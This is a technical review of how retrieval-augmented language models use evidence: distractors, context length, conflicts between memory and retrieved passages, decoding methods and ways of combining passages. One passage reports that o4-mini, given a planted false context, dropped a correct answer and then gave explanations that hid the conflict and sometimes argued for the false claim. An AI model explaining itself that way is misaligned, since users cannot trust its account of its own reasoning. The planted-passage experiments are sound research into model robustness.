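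The grader can matter more than any of the other causes. In one test by Repantis and colleagues, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, gave exactly the reference answer for 24.5% of questions, but its output contained the answer for 70%. Requiring an exact match excludes correct answers with extra words, while checking only that the answer appears gives credit to outputs that also list wrong candidates. A grader that judges meaning would probably give a score between the two, and the choice of grader could make the same model look like a poor reader or a fairly good one.

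### Distractors and the number of passages

Adding distractors to the gold evidence usually makes the context longer, so a lower score could come from either change. Repantis and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing two contexts of nearly the same length. Both had 20 excerpts of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the top BM25 results that didn't contain the answer string. In the easier version, they kept four of these and replaced the other 15 with real passages from much further down the ranking.

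| Text given to the reader | Phi-2, exact | Phi-2, F1 | Qwen2.5 1.5B, exact | Qwen2.5 1.5B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold excerpt alone | 52.5% | 0.704 | 51.5% | 0.683 |
| With 19 hard distractors | 24.5% | 0.459 | 22.0% | 0.387 |
| With 4 hard and 15 easier ones | 30.5% | 0.516 | 26.5% | 0.455 |

Distractors that resembled the question did more harm than other text of the same length. Replacing them recovered about 23% of the lost F1 for both models. Resemblance could account for a larger share of the loss, since four hard distractors remained. But with 80-word excerpts, Qwen2.5's recovery shrank to 0.02 in F1 and disappeared in exact matches, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how the experimenter cuts the text.

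In real systems, models are likely to face distracting passages, which are harder to ignore than random filler. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that strong retrieval pipelines systematically rank highly distracting passages near the top. A test that supplies the correct document alongside random filler will therefore tend to make a model look more robust than it will be in use.

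The number of documents can matter even when the total length doesn't change. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues tested multi-hop questions, dividing the context among more documents while keeping the context length and the position of the relevant text constant. Most models lost up to 20% of their performance, but Qwen2 did about equally well with any number of documents. One possible explanation is that each new document changes the subject, and some models have more trouble keeping track of which facts belong together.

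Retrieving more passages adds both evidence and distractors. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the top 50, 100 or 200 Wikipedia pages from a BM25 search. On Natural Questions, recall rose from 76% to 82% and then 87%, while exactly correct answers went from 55.9% to 57.2% and then 56.9%. The two other datasets showed the same small rise and fall. The drop at 200 pages is too small to matter much, but the model did not benefit from the additional evidence.

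Vladika and Matthes (2025), in *On the Influence of Context Size and Model Choice*, found that answers stopped improving after about 15 snippets. But GPT-5's answers were still improving at 100 passages on the multi-article questions that Banerjee and colleagues used, so 15 isn't a general limit.

### Position and length

In experiments, models from 2023 such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 1.3 used evidence best when it was at the beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle. This "lost in the middle" effect led some developers to put the highest-ranked passages at both ends.

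Later results are less uniform. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* tested four models and found that the effect of position depended on the type and number of distractors, and that weak positions were not only in the middle. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) measured input length as a share of the model's maximum. As inputs approached that limit, the disadvantage specific to the middle disappeared.

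Position still affects some newer models. *BERAG* (2026) tested two generations of a model that answers questions about images, using the same 256 questions and moving the gold document within a list of 20. Qwen2-VL did poorly when the document was between fifth and twelfth place. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, scored higher overall but still did much better when the document was among the first four.

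In *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), Gabín, Pérez and Parapar repeated experiments on position and context size with current models. They found that a small set of questions can hide or exaggerate an effect of order, so they drew repeated subsets to find how many questions they needed for a stable result.

In a further test that replaced the guaranteed gold documents with a real retriever's output, the effects of order and context size depended strongly on retrieval quality and on the model, and conclusions from the idealised tests didn't always carry over. This makes sense if a favoured position increases the influence of whatever passage is there. Putting the top result first would then help when it contains the answer and do extra harm when it is a distractor.

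Longer inputs might also hurt performance even without distractors. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming and inserted irrelevant essays between the information and the question. They tested retrieval, meaning a model's ability to find text within its own context, by asking it to copy out the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions.

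A model that can copy a text when asked may not attend to it when solving the problem. Du and colleagues therefore blocked the model's access to all the irrelevant tokens. The model could then attend only to the information and the question, as in the short version, but the two were still thousands of tokens apart. Performance fell by a similar amount, which suggests distance itself can interfere with how a model uses information.

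The evidence for larger models is weaker. Du and colleagues filled the gap with up to 30,000 blank spaces and tested three commercial models from 2024. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 1 on general knowledge and none on adding up a few numbers from a list. Gemini gained 6 points on mathematics. Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on general knowledge but only 6 on mathematics. This difference is so large that a problem with its answer format may partly explain it.

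Du and colleagues also tested a simple remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, and the system then puts this copy directly before the question in a new, shorter prompt. This improved GPT-4o's results on a synthetic benchmark by up to 4%. In effect, the model selects its own evidence, but this requires an extra run, and the model may leave out something relevant.

Xia reports a much steeper decline on synthetic questions. With 4,000 tokens of text, the three models recovered 79% to 100% of the benefit of the gold evidence. The share fell to between 54% and 62% at 8,000 tokens, about 30% at 16,000 and about 15% at 32,000.

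This pattern looks like the result of a technical cut-off in the input. Xia spread the evidence evenly over ten positions. If a model received only the last 4,800 tokens, the evidence would be visible 60% of the time at 8,000 tokens, 30% at 16,000 and 15% at 32,000. All three models scored very close to these figures. The models also recovered little at 32,000 tokens when the evidence was early or in the middle. Xia set the software to accept 32,768 tokens, so a cut-off may not be what happened. But until someone rules it out, the result is poor evidence that the models read long texts so badly.

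The strongest models of late 2026 seem to lose much less from extra text. In the tests by Sourati and colleagues, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 2 to 5 points lower with all pages than with the gold pages, while the two Gemini 2.5 models scored 18 to 24 points lower. The system split any document over eight pages into batches and then combined the findings, so these results don't isolate the effect of length. Selecting pages helped only some of the models. The three strongest scored 3 to 4 points higher with all pages than with three retrieved pages, but the Gemini models scored 3 to 6 points lower and Gemma 3 12B scored 9 points lower.

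## When the evidence contradicts what the model remembers

A language model may have one answer in memory and receive a passage that gives another. Each answer can be right or wrong, which makes four cases. The table uses invented counts for 100 questions.

| | Evidence right | Evidence wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory right | 50 | 5 |
| Memory wrong | 35 | 10 |

A model that always follows the context answers 85 of these questions correctly, and one that always relies on its memory answers 55. A model that always picked the right source would answer 90, since neither source is right for the other 10. The choice matters only for the 40 questions where exactly one source is right. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls these cases correction, where the model should replace a wrong memory with the evidence, and resistance, where it should keep a correct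 memory despite wrong evidence.

How often each case occurs depends on the questions and the documents. On a mix of general-knowledge and biomedical questions, *Astute RAG* (2024) found that memory was right in 47.4% of conflicts and the retrieved text in 52.6%, so either fixed rule would have failed about half the time. If a fact has changed since the model's training, memory is nearly always wrong. (Retrieved passages can also contradict each other, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) treats as a separate kind of conflict.)

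### Outdated answers despite current evidence

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested whether models with web search update facts that changed after their training. They collected 225 such facts, including athletes' transfers, company revenues, deaths and new warnings on drug labels. All the changes took effect after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers had reported. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model, gave the current answer to only 23% of the open-ended questions.

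The researchers first ran Luna with OpenAI's own web search. In one case they asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the false claim, citing PayPal's website.

They then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations (five models, one of them run with and without reasoning) the same ten saved search results for each fact, always including a page with the current answer. Each result had a title, a URL and a snippet. The models could open pages or answer from the snippets alone.

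| Model | Open questions correct | Searches that opened no page | Answers with a contradicting citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, OpenAI's search | 93.5% | 53.6% | 2.6% |
| Luna, saved results | 91.8% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% | 6.4% |
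| Qwen3 8B | 85.8% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

The accuracy figures exclude questions that a model declined to answer. Search raised every model's accuracy at judging claims by 27 to 42 points. It is less clear that models need to open pages, since Gemma 4 31B opened far fewer than gpt-oss-120b and did about as well on open questions. Luna's behaviour changed greatly between the two search tools, so the share of searches where a model opened no pages depends on the tool as well as the model.

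Answers from snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3% (8 of 632) when the model cited a page it had opened. Opening the page may not be what prevented the errors, because Qwen3 8B, the smallest model, opened the fewest pages and would probably have made more mistakes anyway. Some facts were also harder than others. With the saved results, 13% of answers were outdated on the questions where Luna had given outdated answers using OpenAI's search, compared with 5% on the rest.

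Results varied greatly by type of fact. In sports, 20.2% of the open-weight models' answers were outdated when they relied only on snippets, compared with 2.1% (one of 48) when they cited an opened page. At least one snippet named the player's current club for 72% of the sports facts, but at least one named the old club for 70%, so a model that read only the snippets often had to choose between the two. For drug labels, the snippets contained the new text for only 8% of facts, so a model usually had to open a page to find it.

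When Walters and colleagues asked for sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers but only 6 of 694 current ones. A user who followed the link from an outdated answer would usually have found the correction. Checking whether a cited page contradicts an answer is a looser test than checking whether the answer came from that page.

A more direct experiment used 50 claims that named an athlete's former club and varied how the model got the evidence. The table shows how often three models endorsed the outdated claims. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

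| Evidence | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results to choose from | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The right page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Putting the athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt nearly eliminated errors by Gemma and gpt-oss-20b. Gemma hadn't opened a page in any of its 14 failures, so it had failed to retrieve the evidence rather than misread it. Qwen3 8B still endorsed eight outdated claims with the page in its prompt, more than it had with no evidence. One possible reason is that it often declined to judge claims without evidence. Another is that a player's page usually mentions his former clubs.

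In an ordinary search, the question comes before the opened pages. Walters and colleagues therefore tried repeating the full question after each opened page. On a harder task, in which the model had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, this corrected 41 of 157 failures. Because they reran only the failures, some of these corrections may be due to chance, and the experiment doesn't show whether repeating the question would have made any right answers wrong.

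### Competing answers inside the model

When the right page is in the prompt and the model still gives the old answer, the page may have had no effect on the answer, or too small an effect to change it. Walters and colleagues looked for signs of such an effect in three open-weight models.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every position in the text, and the model converts the last layer's numbers into a score for each possible next word. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, showing which answer would score highest if the model stopped there.

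The researchers used two prompts for each player. Both stated his old club in a short list of facts and asked where he plays now, but only one included his current Wikipedia page. They compared the two prompts to measure how much the page raised the new club's score and lowered the old club's. For Anthony Gordon, who had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona, the page raised Barcelona's score in a late layer of Qwen3 8B by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96. Barcelona gained 21.55 on Newcastle, and the model answered Barcelona.

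The next table gives the average changes over the upper third of the layers. The scales differ between models, so only comparisons within a model are meaningful.

| Model | Final answer | Cases | Change in new club's score | Change in old club's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | New club | 62 | +19.03 | −21.19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Old club | 9 | +5.67 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | New club | 23 | +2.34 | −2.39 |
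| gpt-oss-20b | Old club | 34 | +0.92 | −0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | New club | 40 | +9.46 | −7.39 |
| Qwen3 8B | Old club | 13 | +3.42 | −2.41 |

Even in the failures, the page raised the new club's score, so the models hadn't ignored it. In Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, the new club typically ranked above the old one partway through the upper layers, then fell behind in the final ones. Walters and colleagues conclude that the page promotes the new answer but doesn't suppress the old one enough.

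That is only part of the explanation, because the new club's score also rose much less in the failures, by only 30% to 39% as much as in the successes. In gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B, the fall in the old club's score shrank by a similar proportion, as if the page had less effect overall. Gemma was the only model whose failures showed almost no suppression, and it had just nine failures. A second readout, the Jacobian lens, gives more support to the researchers' account, because it shows suppression shrinking more than promotion in all three models.

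The scores show what accompanied a wrong answer, but not what caused it. Testing the cause would require changing the model's internal numbers and seeing whether its answer changed too. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of the prompt, which named the old club, much as a wrong earlier answer in a conversation would.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, did intervene, though on other models and with false passages. They ran each model on questions alone and on the same questions with a contradicting passage, such as one naming Lyon as France's capital. They averaged the internal numbers at one layer for each condition and took the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model answered pushed its answers towards memory, and subtracting it pushed them towards the passage.

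When the passages contained a substituted answer, adjusting Llama 3.1 8B's internal numbers to favour memory raised the share of remembered answers from 33.7% to 56.8%. Adjusting them to favour the passage raised the share of passage answers from 49.4% to 55.5%. These numbers therefore affect which source the model follows, but the result doesn't establish that they caused the failures on athletes' clubs.

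### False evidence that replaces a right answer

A model that readily updates its answers can also give up correct ones. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured this with general-knowledge questions. They took a passage that supported the right answer and changed one statement so that it supported a specific wrong answer of the same type, such as another city. Their measure counts only questions that the model answered correctly without documents:

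misleading rate = questions where the model adopts the planted answer / questions it answered correctly without documents

If a model knows 80 of 100 answers and adopts the planted answer for 16 of those 80, its misleading rate is 20%. The rate excludes the 20 questions the model already couldn't answer. Ordinary accuracy would mix those errors with the 16 new ones.

Each model was tested under two instructions. One told it to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even if they appeared mistaken. The other allowed it to use the documents but told it to prefer its own knowledge when they conflicted with well-known facts. The table shows each model's misleading rate on TriviaQA, averaged over three positions of the false statement in the passage.

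| System | Told to defer to documents | Told to prefer well-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| Seven commercial-API models, mean | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mean | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four trained search agents, mean | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The left column partly measures instruction-following, since a model that repeats the false statement is doing as instructed. The right column is more worrying because those models were allowed to reject the passage and had just answered the question correctly. The search agents (models trained by reinforcement learning to search and answer from the results) were misled most often. Their training may explain this, but they differ from the other models in other ways too.

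The instruction had a similar effect on two other sets of general questions and on medical exams in English and Chinese. On the English medical questions, GPT-5.6's misleading rate was 21.4% when it was told to defer and 9.8% otherwise. Human annotators judged 88% of 1,000 sampled edits fully sound. With only those edits included, the average gap between the instructions rose from 12.3 to 12.8 points, so badly edited passages don't explain the result.

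In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues checked whether telling models to defer to the documents corrects more wrong memories, which might justify the false answers it introduces. They used 500 questions and compressed versions of two 8-billion-parameter models. The instruction made the models adopt false answers more often, by 14.0 points for Llama 3 and 9.7 for Qwen3. When the models had been wrong from memory and received correct evidence, they recovered the right answer 70% to 73% of the time with or without the instruction to defer. The differences were −2.1 and +0.1 points, and both confidence intervals included zero.

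The instruction to defer thus did harm without a measurable benefit in this test. But a model that gets a trivia question wrong may have no firm answer in memory. A model trained before a company changed CEOs, however, may treat the former CEO's name as a well-known fact. An instruction to prefer such facts could then preserve the outdated answer, and the test doesn't cover that case.

The user may get no sign that a document has overridden a right answer. In one example from *FutureBench* (2026), a set of questions with planted false contexts, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra as President Biden's nominee for health secretary when it had no context. When it was given a false context and a prompt labelled "Verify", it adopted the planted name, Julian Castro. The researchers asked the model to explain its answers in 31 similar cases. It didn't mention its earlier answer or point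 out the conflict, and some of the longer explanations argued for the false claim. The researchers chose these cases because the model had failed, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Changing how much a model relies on the context

Instructions are the cheapest way to change a model's reliance on its documents. Context-aware decoding instead changes how the model chooses each word. The model computes its scores for the next word twice, once with the context and once without, and combines them:

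adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with context − a × score without context

The constant a sets how strongly the rule favours the context, and a = 0 is ordinary generation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced the method with a question about how many World Cups Argentina has won. The language model LLaMA answered "two" from its outdated memory, although its document listed wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Suppose the old answer, "two", scores 3.0 without the document and 2.0 with it, and the new answer, "three", scores 0 and 1.5. Ordinary generation prefers "two", by 2.0 to 1.5. With a = 1, the scores become

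two: 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0

three: 2 × 1.5 − 0 = 3.0

If these were the only candidates, the probability of "three" would rise from 38% to 88%, because the document had raised the score for "three" and the rule amplifies that increase.

The rule does the same for a false document, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is true. If a passage says that the capital of France is Lyon, "Paris" could have the same scores as "two" above, and "Lyon" the same scores as "three". The model would have answered Paris despite the passage, but the rule makes it answer Lyon.

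Negative values of a reduce the model's reliance on the context. With a = −0.5, the adjusted score is the average of the scores with and without the context, which gives 2.5 for the old answer and 0.75 for the new one. The model then keeps its correct answer, Paris, but also its outdated answer that Argentina has won two World Cups.

With a = 1, Shi and colleagues raised LLaMA 30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, a version of Natural Questions in which a random name replaces the answer in each passage. Because the replacement answer is false, the score measures how often the model follows the passage. Accuracy with the original passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which already followed passages well, gained only 4 points on NQ-Swap and lost 3 on the original Natural Questions. Although its training had included Natural Questions, the result suggests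 that the method helps less when a model already uses its context. The method also runs the model twice for every word, which *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) counts as doubling the computation.

Jiang and colleagues tested the rule on correction and resistance separately. They first asked each model about a fact in three ways, without context, to find what it reliably knew or got wrong. They then supplied a right or wrong passage. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over four open-weight models from 2023 and 2024.

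| Method | Memory wrong, passage right | Memory right, passage wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 81.7 | 3.1 | 81.8 |
| Context-aware decoding, a = 1 | 46.0 | 0.4 | 38.8 |
| Adaptive method | 83.3 | 22.1 | 85.2 |

Even with ordinary generation, these models almost always abandoned a right answer when the passage was wrong, so context-aware decoding could do little to make them follow the passage more often. Surprisingly, context-aware decoding also did badly when the passage was right. It exaggerates every preference that the context creates, including when to stop writing. Qwen2.5 7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", while Llama 3 8B gave the right answer and then kept copying from the passage. Exact matching counts both as wrong, so the scores overstate how often the model chose the wrong fact.

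No fixed weighting of memory against context worked well for both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. With all the weight on memory, Llama 3 8B kept 92% of its right answers but corrected only 2% of its wrong ones. With three quarters of the weight on the context, it corrected 71% of its wrong answers but kept only 18% of its right ones.

The adaptive method therefore changes the balance at every word. It compares the probability of the model's top choice when the context is included with the probability of its top choice when the context is left out. If the context makes the model more certain, the method favours the context, and otherwise it moves back towards memory. This improved resistance to false passages, but they still overturned more than three quarters of the right answers. The method also lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 60.4% to 48.4% on Natural Questions, where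 the passages were correct. A model's certainty is only a rough guide to whether its source is right, since a false passage can be perfectly clear.

### Comparing methods on useful, conflicting and irrelevant passages

A method that improves a model's performance with one type of passage can make it worse with another, and its inventors often test only the type it targets. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on 11 models, using gold passages, passages that conflict with the model's memory, and irrelevant passages.

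A model scores a point on gold and conflicting passages when it gives the answer the passage supports, and on irrelevant passages when it gives the same answer it gave without a passage. The table shows the results for the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions.

| Method | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 65.0 | 31.0 |
| Better prompt | 75.8 | 66.7 | 29.1 |
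| Fine-tuning | 59.6 | 52.7 | 48.1 |
| Separate checks of relevance and faithfulness | 66.1 | 52.2 | 73.3 |
| Weakening memory components | 75.3 | 64.4 | 26.9 |
| Weakening context components | 76.4 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
| COIECD | 76.2 | 60.1 | 40.8 |
| ACD | 76.3 | 62.1 | 44.6 |

In this case, fine-tuning the model on relevant, irrelevant, conflicting and empty contexts made it better at ignoring irrelevant passages but worse at using the others. Having the model separately check whether the passage is relevant and whether its answer is faithful to the passage had a similar effect without any training, but these checks require extra model runs.

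The next two methods weaken attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads seem to promote remembered answers, while others promote answers from the context. But *Memory vs. Context?* cites earlier work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. This may help explain why weakening them had so little effect here.

COIECD and ACD are related to context-aware decoding. COIECD tries to detect conflicts between the model's memory and the context, and gives the context more weight only where it finds them. ACD shifts weight between memory and context according to how uncertain the model is. For this model, ACD scored 3 points lower on conflicting passages but nearly 14 points higher on irrelevant ones, a better tradeoff than fine-tuning. Averaged over the models, however, none of the seven methods improved overall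 performance much on Natural Questions or on a fact-checking dataset.

Improvements were much larger on CounterFact, a set of short artificial statements such as one placing Barack Obama's birth in France. A revised prompt raised GPT-4.1's score on conflicting statements from 25.7 to 95.6. On conflicting passages from Natural Questions, a revised prompt lowered its score from 54.2 to 49.2. The original CounterFact prompt contained no instructions, so much of the improvement probably came from adding them. A method tested only on short artificial statements can look far more effective than it would be in practice.

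The scores also need careful interpretation. Hagström and colleagues created the conflicting Natural Questions passages by replacing the right answer with a wrong one, so a model scores by repeating the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues would count the same behaviour as being misled. GPT-4.1 may therefore have scored lower than the much smaller Qwen model (54.2 against 65.0) because it was better at judging implausible passages. Some of the Natural Questions passages in the irrelevant category also appear to have been useful, because for 14% of them, most of the models switched to the right answer after reading the passage.

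The better behaviour depends on what the builder knows about the documents. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) recommends following the context when the documents are curated and trusted, or when the model has little reliable knowledge of the subject, as with private files, recent events and statutes. On a set of housing law questions, the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, and combining them with the retrieved text worked no better than using the text alone.

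For other subjects, a system could compare how confident the model is in each answer, but this fails when the model is consistently wrong. In one example from *Don't Pick a Winner*, a model answering from memory named John Maynard Smith as Richard Dawkins's adviser all six times it was asked, although the adviser was Niko Tinbergen.

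## Combining evidence from several passages

Retrieved passages may each contain part of an answer, repeat one another or disagree. A system can bring them together at four points.

| Where passages meet | Input | Output | Cost for k passages | Questions it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The question and all passages | One answer | One run over a long text | Those where distractors surround the evidence |
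| Inside the model | The question with each passage | One answer | k short encoding runs and one joint decoding | Those where one passage is needed to interpret another |
| In the output probabilities | The question with each passage | k sets of probabilities, then an average | k parallel runs | Those that no passage answers alone |
| After separate answers | The question with each passage | k answers or summaries, then a merged answer | k complete outputs and a merging step | Those that no passage answers alone, or where sources copy each other |

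### In the prompt or inside the model

Most current systems place the passages one after another in the prompt, which is called concatenation. The model can then connect a passage about Bong Joon-ho's birthplace with another naming him as the director of *Parasite*. In principle this can work for any question, but it is slow. Attention compares tokens with one another, so ten times as much text needs about 100 times as many comparisons. *MemLLM* (2026) attributes most of the response time to reading the passages, which are typically thousands of tokens long, while the answers are short.

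Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, reduced the computation needed to process many passages with a model called Fusion-in-Decoder. Its encoder turns each passage into vectors separately, along with the question and the article's title. Its decoder then reads the vectors from all the passages together and writes the answer. For 100 passages of 250 tokens, each encoder layer makes about 6 million comparisons, compared with 625 million if the passages were joined into one text.

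On Natural Questions, a version of Fusion-in-Decoder with 220 million parameters answered 48.2% of questions exactly right, compared with 44.5% for the original RAG model of Lewis and colleagues, whose generator had 400 million parameters. Going from 10 to 100 passages improved Fusion-in-Decoder by about 3.5 points, so much of its lead may come from using more passages.

The order of the passages doesn't affect Fusion-in-Decoder's answer, as *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) notes. But the encoder can't use one passage to interpret another. It processes Bong's biography without the information that he directed *Parasite*, so the decoder has to make the connection while writing the answer.

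Most current language models have no separate encoder, but a system can still process passages in advance and store the intermediate results, known as a KV cache. *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) describes a simple version in which the model processes each passage separately and combines them only when it processes the question. This saves time when many requests use the same passages, but it can lower accuracy. *CacheRepair* (2026) therefore uses an additional network to predict what the stored results would have been if the model had processed the passages together.

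### Averaging probabilities

Lewis and colleagues had their model score answers from each passage separately. They then averaged the probabilities, giving more weight to passages that matched the question better:

p(answer | question) = sum over passages of p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

Suppose three passages have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the right answer has a probability of 0.2 given the first, 0.9 given the second and 0.8 given the third. The combined probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.53. The right answer is more likely than not, although its probability given the passage with the most weight is only 0.2.

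The method works poorly when no single passage answers the question. For the question "Where was *Parasite*'s director born?", suppose that Daegu has a probability of 0.05 with the passage that names Bong, 0.10 with the one that gives his birthplace but doesn't mention the film, and 0.02 with a distractor. With the same weights, the combined probability is 0.059. Changing the weights can't raise it above 0.10, because an average can't exceed the largest number being averaged. Daegu could still rank first if every other answer scored even lower, but a model given both useful passages together could assign it a probability near 1.

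Lewis and colleagues also tried averaging at every token, which lets different passages contribute different words. When their model wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, one document had the most influence as it began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another as it began *A Farewell to Arms*. This can also work for a chain of facts if the model writes out the intermediate step instead of giving only the final answer. After "*Parasite*'s director, Bong Joon-ho, was born in", the birthplace passage strongly supports "Daegu".

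*REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) applied token-level averaging to language models without retraining them. It weights each passage in proportion to e raised to the passage's similarity to the input. Because that similarity lies between −1 and 1, the weights stay close together. If one passage has a similarity of 0.8 and nine others have 0.4, the most similar passage gets only 14% of the weight. Even so, ten Wikipedia documents raised the score of OpenAI's Codex on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, from 68.3% to 71.4%.

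*Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Corallo and Papotti, 2026) replaces the average with a maximum. Its method, PCED, applies context-aware decoding to each passage separately and adds 2.5 × log(relevance) to the score of each possible next token. This term penalizes passages that a retriever and reranker scored as less relevant, subtracting about 0.3 for a relevance of 0.9 and 5.8 for a relevance of 0.1. PCED then picks the highest-scoring token across all passages and appends it to the shared output, which every passage's run continues. In one HotpotQA example, the model took the linking name from one document and then the answer from another.

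The table shows how often Mistral Nemo's output contained the reference answer with up to 90 retrieved documents. APE merges separately computed caches, while MapReduce summarises each document and then answers from the summaries.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Natural Questions | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top document only | 54% | 17% | 60% | 75% |
| All documents in the prompt | 64% | 28% | 76% | 74% |
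| APE | 27% | 11% | 38% | 7% |
| MapReduce | 56% | 26% | 62% | 85% |
| PCED, embedding-based relevance | 66% | 34% | 81% | 71% |

APE's accuracy was also low on Natural Questions, where one passage is often enough, so the lack of interaction between passages can't be its only problem. MapReduce did best on QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers. But using only the top document scored 75% there, so the measure probably doesn't require a complete list of answers.

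PCED beat concatenation on three of the four datasets, but it used relevance scores that concatenation did not. Without them, it scored 57% on HotpotQA and 71% on Natural Questions, both below concatenation. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from giving less weight to irrelevant documents, which a good selector could also do before concatenation. Because PCED takes the maximum, a single false passage can also determine the next word if it leads the model to a confident prediction.

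With stored caches, PCED produced its first token in as little as 0.14 seconds, compared with 25.5 seconds for concatenation. The speedup for a full answer was smaller, about 1.7 times for 512 tokens generated from a 65,000-token context. The caches for 1,222 short passages took up 11 gigabytes. At that rate, the 21 million Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues used would need about 190 terabytes. PCED also needs the model's full token scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

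### Collecting facts before answering

A summary of one document can omit a fact that matters only in light of another document. The same can happen when several AI agents research parts of a task and another model merges their reports, a pattern that *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) studies. Working through the facts in order avoids this problem because each step can use the previous answer.

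Gu (2026), in *SupportChain*, has a model answer a multi-hop question as follows:

1. The model splits it into smaller questions, such as "Who directed *Parasite*?" and "Where was that person born?"
2. For the first, the system retrieves eight passages. The model copies a sentence that supports an answer and writes the answer down.
3. The system inserts this answer into the next question and searches again.
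4. The model answers the original question from five of the collected passages and its notes.

On MuSiQue, Qwen3.5 9B had an F1 score of 40.7 when it read the top five passages and 59.8 with this procedure. On HotpotQA, its score rose only from 75.0 to 76.5. The procedure needed about four or five model calls per question, compared with one for simply reading the passages.

The improvement comes from both better searches and better reading, but Gu also measured where the chain first failed. On a development set from MuSiQue, the system retrieved the right passage but drew the wrong answer from it for 33.2% of questions, and failed to retrieve the passage for 5.2%. This suggests that a small model struggles more with reading than with searching, at least when each search targets one fact. However, the test collections held only about 6,000 to 12,000 passages, which makes searching easier.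 Gu also turned off the model's built-in reasoning, which might have carried out some of these steps anyway.

When a system answers a question in steps, an early mistake affects the later steps. If it is asked where a film's director was born and identifies the wrong director, it will search for the wrong person's birthplace. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) stores the answers to smaller questions in a table and reuses them when a later question needs the same fact. This saves model calls, but a wrong entry could make several answers wrong.

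SupportChain can also run the chain several times with different plans. A small statistical model estimates each run's reliability r, and the support for an answer is

support = 1 − product of (1 − r) over the runs that reached it

Two runs with a reliability of 0.3 give a combined support of 0.51, so a single run with a reliability of 0.8 outweighs them. On MuSiQue, with the same four runs, this rule scored 63.0, compared with 59.6 for majority voting and 59.8 for letting the model choose. On HotpotQA, the three methods scored about the same.

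The formula treats the runs' errors as independent, so ten agreeing runs with a reliability of 0.3 each would have a support of 0.97, even if they all misread the same passage.

### Ten copies are not ten sources

Majority voting also assumes that sources make errors independently. If three sources answer a yes/no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such sources, it is right 92% of the time. If the other sources all copied the first, the majority is right only 70% of the time however many there are, and ten copies of one error would outvote a single correct source.

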